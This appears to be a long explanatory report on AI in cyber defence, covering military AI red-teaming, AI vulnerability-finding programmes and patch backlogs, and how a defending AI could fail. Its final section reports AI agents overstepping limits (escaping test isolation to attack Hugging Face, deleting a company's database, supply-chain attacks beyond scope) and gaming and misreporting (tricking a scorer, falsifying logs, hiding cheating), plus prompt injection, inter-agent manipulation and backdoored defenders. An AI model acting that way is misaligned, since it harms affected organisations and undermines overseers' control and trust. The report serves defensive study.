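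DARPA's SABER programme is meant to create a red team that would attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft with a mix of physical tricks, misleading inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. The attacks would cover the target-recognition models that HACMS left out, and combining methods is realistic because an enemy would not limit itself to one. DARPA does not seem to have published results yet on how well battlefield AI withstands such attacks.

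Red-team testing before delivery cannot detect later intrusions, so weapons also need monitoring in service, which may be weaker than the guidance suggests. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

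### The override dilemma

A link that lets a commander stop a weapon also gives an attacker commands to block or forge. Cofer and colleagues dealt with this by treating every properly authenticated command as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because they thought it wrong to limit in advance what a military operator may do. They acknowledged that there is no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, and that nobody can guarantee a command will arrive under jamming.

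Designers can choose how much the link is able to do:

| | Enemy jams the link | Enemy steals the key | Commander wants to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | The weapon follows its instructions for lost contact | The enemy can redirect the weapon | Possible while the link works |
| Abort only | The abort command may not arrive | The enemy can stop the weapon but not redirect it | Possible while the link works |
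| No link after launch | No effect | No effect during flight | Impossible |

What a weapon does when it loses contact matters as much as the type of link it uses. Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons with an abort link, commanders later want to stop 20 of them, and the enemy jams half of the links at random. If weapons carry on after losing contact, commanders can stop only ten of the 20. If weapons abandon the attack after losing contact, all 20 stop, but so do 490 others that should have continued. With no link, all 20 unwanted attacks go ahead.

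An enemy who knows how a weapon responds to losing contact with its commander can exploit that response. If the weapon returns home, a cheap jammer becomes an effective defence against it. If it carries on, jamming takes away the commander's last chance to prevent a mistake. Armies can vary the response by mission. A missile aimed at a warship far out at sea might reasonably carry on, whereas a drone searching for vehicles near a town should probably stop.

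A stolen key changes the calculation. Suppose it lets the enemy abort all 1,000 attacks, and the army considers one wrongful attack as bad as ten failed missions. If weapons carry on after losing contact, the abort link prevents ten wrongful attacks, which is worth 100 missions. Ignoring the missions that would fail anyway, the link is worth having as long as the chance of such a theft is below

100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.

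The numbers are invented, but an army that wants to avoid wrongful attacks should accept some risk that an enemy will cancel its missions. Giving each weapon its own key, instead of using one key for the whole fleet, lowers that risk.

Continuous control is harder to justify for a weapon that can finish its task alone, because a stolen key would let the enemy choose the target. A geofence that no radio message can change would limit the damage, but it would prevent the commander from sending the weapon to a new area. An abort-only receiver accepts so few commands that engineers might be able to verify its software completely. The weapon would still need to abort safely, without dropping its explosives or landing beside the enemy.

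### Why weapons take so long to repair

Weapons can go unpatched for months. The contractor often owns the source code, so the army may be unable to patch it. Old processors may lack the memory for modern security software, and the people who understood the original program may have retired. Some weapons spend months in storage or at sea without a network connection. Cofer and colleagues also cite certification, because a change to flight software can require new evidence that the aircraft is safe.

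This caution is sensible, because a bad patch could make a weapon miss or fire by mistake. But it also gives an enemy who already knows about the flaw more time to use it. Any estimate of what AI could save depends on how long each step takes:

| Step | Now | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the flaw and write a repair | 20 days | 1 day |
| Test the repair | 60 days | 30 days |
| Obtain approvals | 30 days | 30 days |
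| Install it on every weapon | 40 days | 40 days |
| Total | 150 days | 101 days |

In this invented example, AI makes the first step 20 times faster, but the whole process becomes only about a third shorter.

AI could probably help most with analysing code and preparing tests. It can examine a compiled program without the source code, although the contract may still forbid the army to change the program. AI could also write formal proofs, which suit an unreliable tool because a computer can reject any invalid step. People would still have to check that the specification describes what they want. Pentagon rules bar developers from entering non-public code into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems.

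Approvals could become faster without AI. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, the defence secretary told the armed services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo is also meant to cut some approvals for tested systems to days or weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, but a similar rule could help with patches for other weapons. Somebody would have to decide which changes are material, and changing one line of a targeting program may be more dangerous than replacing all its maps.

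Separation could make that decision easier. If engineers can prove that the camera software cannot affect flight control, they have a good case for testing a camera patch without repeating every flight test. AI cannot do much about installation, because a technician may still have to travel to each weapon and connect a cable.

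## What AI-driven defence can do so far

To repair a flaw, defenders have to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix, test it and install the patch. Meanwhile, they also have to watch for intruders and respond to them. AI systems have become very good at the early steps, but people still do or approve most of the later ones.

| Step | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
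| Find a flaw | Read code and look for mistakes an attacker could use | Choose which code to search |
| Confirm it | Build and run a test that triggers the flaw | Judge whether it matters |
| Write a fix | Draft a change to the code | Review and often revise the draft |
| Test the fix | Repeat the attack and run the program's usual tests | Decide whether the tests are enough |
| Install it | Little, since ordinary automatic updates don't need AI | Approve the update, and sometimes visit the machine |
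| Watch for intrusion | Sort alerts and investigate odd activity | Decide which alerts to pursue |
| Respond | Suggest actions, or isolate a program | Approve most actions that could stop a service |

Commercial products now link several of these steps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes how AI agents from Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber-defence programme, try to break into a customer's application within agreed limits. If they succeed, other agents trace the flaw through the code and draft a patch. The customer's engineers review and test the patch before adding it, and the attacking agents can then try again. Anthropic's competing product, *Claude Security*, also drafts patches, and users must approve any change before it ships.

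### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The most controlled public test of the steps before a patch is installed was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, the systems earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, as well as for speed and accuracy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams competed in the semifinals in 2024 and seven in the final, which ended in August 2025.

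DARPA planted 70 flaws in real programs totalling 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the seven AIxCC finalist teams together found 54 flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA has also published shares of 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinals. The higher figures match the same counts out of 63, so DARPA may have dropped seven planted flaws from the total. All these figures are for the teams combined, and any single system probably did worse.

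The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The teams supplied 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java. Firmware and machine controllers are usually written in C, and the teams patched none of the real C flaws, so the results may not apply to such equipment. Nobody knows how many other real flaws the programs contained, so a success rate for them can't be calculated.

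DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a reported flaw or a combination, and several teams could succeed at the same one. Dividing the total spending by the number of planted flaws that at least one team patched gives a much higher figure:

$359,000 ÷ 43 ≈ $8,300.

This cost covers only computing and AI models, not two years of engineers' salaries. It is still reasonable compared with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

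### Firefox and the first months of Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. About 50 partners used it to search their own software and after a month had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The figure of 10,000 does not show how many flaws the partners repaired. Anthropic was withholding most details until users had installed the fixes.

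Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried using older models to find flaws in code, but too many of the reported flaws weren't real. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the models have since improved, and the engineers have built software that lets a model write a test for a suspected flaw, run it and discard the suspicion if the test doesn't trigger the flaw. They ran many copies at once, each searching a particular file. The rest of the system removes duplicate reports and tracks each flaw until a fix reaches users.

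Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Counting flaws found by any method, Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

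Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best evidence that AI can improve the security of a large program, because Mozilla shipped the fixes. But more than 100 people worked long days to write and review the code. An attacker would also normally have to combine several of the 180 serious flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox keeps each website in a sandbox, a sealed compartment with few permissions. Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of crash are exploitable, without checking whether an attack would work in practice.

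### What happened to the open-source findings

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | A Claude model thinks there is a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm has checked |
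| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm thinks the flaw is real, even if others knew of it or the maintainers won't fix it |
| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainers have received a report, in 3,225 cases without an outside check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers have replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have installed |

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported findings. In May, they had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws (14%), and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of the usual 90 days for a repair had yet to pass. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes minor flaws, but repairs have clearly not caught up with reports. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

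The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its totals. VulnCheck itself attributed 442 CVEs (public identifiers for known flaws) to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. But even Anthropic's higher count of repairs rose by only 208 between early September and early November, while the number of candidate flaws grew by 11,813.

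The confirmation rate is also in dispute. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The curl reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves checking to maintainers. Confirmation was more common when two European Union bodies used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they had assessed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

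A real flaw may still be unimportant. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) compared the severity ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. AI models therefore seem better at recognising a mistake in code than at judging its consequences, perhaps because they have less information than the maintainers about how people use the program.

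Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time. VulnCheck also has an interest here, since it sells information about which flaws attackers use. Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

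### Results from OpenAI and Google

By June 2026, OpenAI had scanned more than 30 million changes to its customers' own code, and human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed.

OpenAI also runs a project for open-source software with Trail of Bits. Security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers receive them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). This avoids some of the trouble at curl but doesn't remove the backlog. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports 1,995 findings, 679 written patches and 466 accepted ones as of 25 October 2026.

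Trail of Bits then checked more than 130 of the accepted changes for regressions, meaning things that worked before the change and no longer did, and found 21. Sixteen affected a program's behaviour, four affected building or testing, and one affected speed. None broke a security protection. The company was reviewing its own work, but a rate of up to 16 regressions per 100 changes is a good reason to keep testing patches before installing them, even when engineers have reviewed them.

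In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that it had found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and 81 new flaws in Firefox. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue if that figure covers only the kernel. The same article says the software's owners have patched everything, whereas Fernholz writes that OpenAI prepared patches for the kernel. Fernholz's version seems more plausible, since kernel maintainers could hardly review and accept 948 changes that quickly.

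In July 2025 Google said that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, and that attackers already knew about the flaw and were about to use it. In October 2025 Google DeepMind reported that CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

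### The repair backlog

A flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix. Suppose that AI systems and reviewers confirm 500 flaws a month in a large collection of software, and that maintainers can repair 200. After a year, the backlog is

(500 − 200) × 12 = 3,600 flaws.

If maintainers repair 200 flaws a month in the order they were listed, a flaw added to a list of 3,600 will wait 18 months. An attacker with a similar model can search the same software and use any unrepaired flaws they find. With a 1% chance of finding each one, the attacker could expect to find 36.

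The defenders' list of these flaws becomes a target, because whoever steals it gets the results without having to search. The flaws existed before the defenders' search and would still be a risk if left undiscovered. Other people also find the same flaws independently. Garrity identified 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, although some of those may be repeats of its own.

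Releasing a patch helps customers who install it within days, but it can temporarily put those who take months at greater risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the developer changed, and then attack everyone who has not yet updated. AI speeds up this comparison too.

Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic says customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic also says it will gradually move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

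Removing unnecessary code, or making it harder to reach, can reduce the danger from undiscovered flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. One was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. It contained 4,500 lines of experimental code that anyone could reach without logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The next version made about 20% of OpenSSH's code unreachable without logging in. A single update like this can protect against many flaws, which makes it useful for equipment that is rarely updated.

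### Watching for intruders and responding

The published evidence on detection and response is much more limited. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone took over a customer's email account. The US Army says monitoring software isolated a suspicious application during tests of its command platform. Both examples are encouraging, but neither shows how often the system misses attacks or raises false alarms.

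A detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate both matter because attacks are rare compared with normal activity. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that flags 90% of the malicious events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones produces nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are real, and human analysts soon stop taking them seriously.

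An AI system could help analysts a lot by investigating every alert. If it correctly dismissed 99% of about 1,000 false alerts, analysts would have to look at only about ten of them, plus the real ones. But an attacker would try hard to make the real alerts look harmless, so a useful test would need skilled attackers who know that an AI system is investigating the alerts, as well as ordinary network traffic.

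### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Mozilla thinks AI will favour defenders. Its *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to benefit because experts could find flaws that automated tools missed. An attacker could pay an expert for months to find one flaw, but a defender could not afford to have experts search everything. Mozilla has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. Since a program contains a finite number of flaws, defenders could eventually find them all.

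Defenders have other advantages. They own the source code and can find and fix flaws before release. They can prove that critical parts of a program meet a specification, as engineers did for an experimental helicopter. They can also change a design so that a type of attack stops working. Mozilla had done this in one part of Firefox, and its records show that the AI repeatedly tried that type of attack and failed.

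An attacker needs only one way in and, unlike a defender, doesn't have to wait for approval or worry about regressions. Suppose a program has 500 flaws, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each one the defenders don't fix. If *n* flaws are left, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Share of flaws repaired | Flaws left | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
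|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 99.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 93% |
| 99% | 5 | 41% |
| 99.8% | 1 | 10% |

Repairing the first 450 flaws barely hinders this attacker. Most of the benefit comes from repairing the last few, so a defender halfway through the clean-up may be hardly any safer. A second layer of defence helps considerably. If the attacker also needs a flaw in a separate sandbox, with the same 41% chance of success, the chance of getting through both layers falls to about 17%.

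AI may weaken layered defences, because models are also learning to combine flaws. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes how an Anthropic model escaped the sandbox of Google's Chrome browser, starting from a web page. Google fixed the flaws behind 62 CVEs from this work, but a criminal with a similar model would not have reported them.

Mozilla's argument also depends on new code not adding flaws faster than defenders remove them. Mozilla admits that programs written largely by AI could become too complex for people to understand. OpenAI found 81 new flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla's clean-up, which shows that many remained even after the developers had searched intensively.

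Skilled attacks are also becoming cheaper. Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, told Fernholz that he asked an OpenAI model to look for more flaws in some code where he had once found a flaw that was just as serious. Two hours later he had one that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He spent about $5,000 to find several such exploits.

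### The UK's attack ranges

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack by having them complete a series of steps in order on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, and the other imitates an industrial control system and has seven. In March 2026 the institute reported that the best model it had tested completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with a fixed amount of computing power, and that models completed fewer than two of the seven industrial steps. According to Anthropic, by May Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both ranges.

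The speed of this improvement is more worrying than the result. The ranges had no human defenders and few of the defensive tools of a real network, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Intruders in a real network have to stay unnoticed while they look around and copy files. The tests therefore show that a model can take over a weakly defended network without help, but not that it could do so where competent people are watching.

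AI probably favours defenders in software like Firefox, which has a large professional team and updates itself within days. It probably favours attackers, at least for some years, wherever fixes take months. Anthropic also expects better software in the long run, after a dangerous period. The length of this period will depend more on how quickly people can install fixes than on how quickly AI can find flaws.

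### How far the results apply to laboratories

A frontier laboratory is well placed to benefit because it owns much of its code, employs excellent programmers, can use its best models before anyone else and can update most of its servers quickly. It also relies on open-source software that Glasswing has examined. Anthropic says the projects it scans support much of its own infrastructure. The company's list of flaws includes several in the Linux kernel and one in Firecracker, a program that keeps customers' virtual computers apart on a shared server. Repairing such flaws could remove a thief's route to model weights.

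Many thefts do not depend on a software flaw. Physical access, human intelligence and stolen credentials account for 16 of the 38 methods on RAND's list, and better code would do little against most of them. Linwei Ding used access that Google had given him. An AI system that watches how staff use files might have noticed him sooner, but the published results on finding flaws do not show how well it would do this.

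There seems to be no public test in which an AI system defends a laboratory's weights against professionals trying to steal them. A laboratory could arrange one by placing worthless files the same size as its weights on a realistic copy of its network and giving a red team several weeks to get them out. Running the same exercise with and without the AI would show how much the AI helped. The laboratory would have good reasons to keep some details secret, but it could publish the success rates.

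### Factory equipment and firmware

Some of the results apply to factories too. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in open62541, free software that industrial machines use to exchange data. Poland's national cyber-response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, which direct traffic between networks. Its researchers tested the flaws on real systems and, after MikroTik released fixes, confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had seen. This evidence is unusually complete, missing only whether the routers' owners installed the fixes.

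Defenders may not have the source code for much of the firmware and factory software they use. Kumari reports that Claude worked out how some of Google's closed-source Android software behaved and exploited weaknesses in it to get past a phone's lock screen. A chipmaker could use the same skill to check a supplier's firmware before installing it, but analysing software cannot reveal a circuit that someone has added to the chip.

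A chip factory would still have to stop production to install many patches, so in the near term AI will probably be more useful for monitoring the factory's network than for patching its systems. OpenAI has announced a partnership with Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, but no public test seems to show an AI system protecting a working chip factory, or the power and cooling systems of an AI data centre, from a live attack.

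### Autonomous weapons

The evidence is weakest for weapons. NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's models to help protect its networks, and has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month. This figure doesn't measure how much safer the networks have become. Protecting the networks of a military headquarters is also much closer to protecting a company than to protecting a drone that is out of radio contact.

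AI should find flaws in a weapon's ordinary software about as well as it does in other software, especially if the army has the source code. Writing good patches may be harder, since the flight software may be in C and a mistake could crash the aircraft. Certification would still delay installation, and patching this software would not fix an onboard AI model that a decoy can fool.

There seems to be no public test of an AI system that repairs an autonomous weapon, or detects and stops an attack on one in flight. In DARPA's helicopter tests, people had designed the protection in advance. An army that wanted to rely on AI to respond to attacks during a mission would first have to run its own tests, including some in which the intruder attacks the defending AI as well as the weapon.

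## How a defending AI could fail or be turned

An AI system that defends a network needs much the same access as the network's senior administrators, and an attacker would want all of it. The system has to read code and activity records to find flaws and intruders, and it needs permission to change settings, disconnect machines and install patches to respond to them.

| Permission | What the defender does with it | What an attacker could do with it |
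|---|---|---|
| Read code and logs | Look for flaws and signs of intrusion | Copy the list of unrepaired flaws and learn what nobody watches |
| Change settings | Close an exposed service | Open one, or turn off an alarm |
| Isolate machines | Stop an intruder from spreading | Halt a training run or cut off a command post |
| Install fixes | Repair a flaw on every machine | Put harmful code on every machine |

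Someone who took over the defender would gain its access to every server without breaking into the machines one by one. The intruder's activity might also look normal, because staff expect a defender to open unfamiliar files and change things at odd hours. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* therefore recommends treating AI agents as "digital insiders with delegated authority". Laboratories try to give as few people as possible access to their model weights, but a defender that can inspect every server has access to them too.

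A defending AI can fail in four main ways. It may make a mistake and repeat it everywhere. An attacker may manipulate it through the text and data it reads. An attacker may also compromise the model itself or the company that supplies it. The AI may also do things that its operator never authorised.

### An honest mistake on every machine

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that these were under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

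CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule in the update that compared 21 pieces of information about an event, when Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the 21st, went past the end of the list and crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read it. A crash in an ordinary program would have left the rest of the computer running, but part of Falcon runs in the operating system's kernel, where it can monitor and block almost anything and where a crash stops the whole computer.

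The CrowdStrike update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It affected an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software was back online.

CrowdStrike describes the faulty rules as separate from Falcon's AI models, so this was not an AI failure. But an AI system that wrote its own rules or patches and installed them immediately could make the same kind of mistake, and might have many chances a day to make it.

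AI agents have already made destructive mistakes at individual companies. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, erased the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Vallas says in *Containing AI agents of chaos* that the agent was trying to fix an apparent configuration problem and found a credential with far too many permissions in an unrelated file. Vallas works for a company that sells a security product, but ITPro also reports the deletion and says no attacker seems to have been involved.

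Rushed repairs can cause outages even when they are necessary. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes some of the disruption in November 2026, including at banks and the National Security Agency, to a rapid series of patches for flaws that AI had found. The institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, thinks leaving the flaws unpatched could have been worse, but concedes that the causes need more investigation.

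### Manipulation through text and data

A defending AI has to read material that attackers write, such as emails, file names, comments in code and log entries. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its operator. The instructions could tell the AI to ignore an alert or isolate a healthy machine.

An attacker can also mislead a model about the purpose of its work. In 2025 a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to run much of an intrusion campaign against about 30 organisations. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that the group's software gave Claude thousands of small technical tasks that each looked like ordinary security work, and only the sequence revealed an intrusion. Claude was not defending a network, but a defending AI routinely does the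 same kind of work. People still set the campaign's objectives, and they had to check Claude's results because it often claimed access it didn't have.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models it was testing had tried to manipulate people and software outside the test. In one case, described on Willison's weblog, an agent submitted code with a hidden prompt injection to an outside project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

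Messages between agents carry a similar risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A team of defending agents with the same weakness could spread one successful manipulation across a whole network.

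### A compromised model or supplier

An attacker could control the defender's model without deceiving it, by planting a backdoor that makes it ignore one group's activity while it catches everyone else. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the backdoor. An attacker who controlled a supplier's update system could reach all of the supplier's customers, as CrowdStrike did by accident with a faulty update.

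Current models could do a lot of damage with such access. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in every completed run of simulations with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that this does not show the models could evade a capable security team. But a compromised AI defender would start with privileged access and might be part of that team.

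The software supporting a defending AI matters as much as the model. OpenAI used another company's software to control its test agents' access to program packages, and the agents compromised that software through previously unknown flaws. If a defending AI depends on such a service to limit its permissions, it could exceed them by exploiting flaws in the service.

A supplier can also fail a customer by refusing to help, because safety restrictions that stop criminals from studying an attack can stop the victim too. When the model repository Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026, the restrictions of American frontier models hindered the work, so Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)).

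An AI laboratory would naturally use its own best model as the defender. If that model has a hidden flaw, the research agents it is supposed to watch may have the same flaw. Buying a defender from a competitor would avoid this problem, but it would give the competitor's product access to the laboratory's secrets.

### Action beyond its authority

The clearest evidence of AI agents exceeding their authority comes from tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. None of these agents was deployed as a defender, and the testers had usually removed safeguards that are in the versions customers use.

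The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. They ran mainly on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was testing along with GPT-5.6 Sol. They had neither the cyber safeguards nor the automatic review used in OpenAI's products. They were supposed to solve security exercises in isolation. OpenAI reports that they instead reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

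METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents shared information through an unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

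Difficult goals seem to have made this worse. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed. Keeping every intruder out may also be impossible, so a defender that never gives up could turn to increasingly drastic measures.

OpenAI says a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also says its automatic review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These claims are encouraging for deployed systems, but the independent investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and even a rare failure could be serious in a defender that runs all the time.

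Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own security tests. A configuration error had left another company's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* says that in incidents caused by configuration errors, testers had told the models they were in a simulation. Those models may have mistaken real companies for fictional ones. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, but continued anyway.

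In the AISI incident, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that block cyber attacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers regard these actions as a few connected behaviours, so they should not count as 19 separate cases.

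AISI later tested this kind of behaviour entirely in simulation, again with the filters off. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have detected the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

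By contrast, OpenAI's own figures from a test cited in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* show that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Whether a model respects limits evidently depends a lot on the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A buyer would therefore have to test a defending AI in conditions close to those in which it will work.

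### What the remedies cost in speed

Defenders could narrow permissions so that one agent can read code, another can propose repairs, and a separate program can install only those repairs that somebody has approved. Permissions could also expire after each task. This would have helped at PocketOS, where one credential was enough to delete both the data and the backups. But narrow permissions would delay the response whenever an attack requires access that nobody foresaw, and an agent that sees only part of a network may miss an intruder who moves between parts.

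In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked rules for AI agents' permissions as the third most important priority for AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had contained 1% of the computers that crashed in 2024, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. With three groups and a four-hour wait after each of the first two, the last machines get a fix eight hours late, which could be too slow for a flaw that attackers are already using. Staging also works better against crashes than against a backdoor, which may do nothing until long after the last group has installed it.

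**Independent logs.** An operator can't rely on the defender's own account of what it did. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, and that models did not reliably report this when asked. Greenblatt describes how OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their actions. They altered some logs, but investigators did not see them change the original records behind the transcripts. A separate system that the defender cannot edit should therefore record each action. Recording adds almost no delay, but somebody has to read the logs and act on them. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to the agents' test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

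A defending AI should need human approval for irreversible acts. It could disconnect an office laptop by itself, because a technician can reconnect it, but it should have to ask before deleting a backup. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Separate software should therefore block the action until a person approves it through a channel the AI can't write to.

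Human approval can take minutes or hours, and it stops being a useful check when there are too many requests. If a defending AI made 500 requests a day and each took three minutes to check, checking them all would take 25 hours, and tired staff would start to approve requests without reading them. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and these made up 2% of the total, checking would take half an hour a day.

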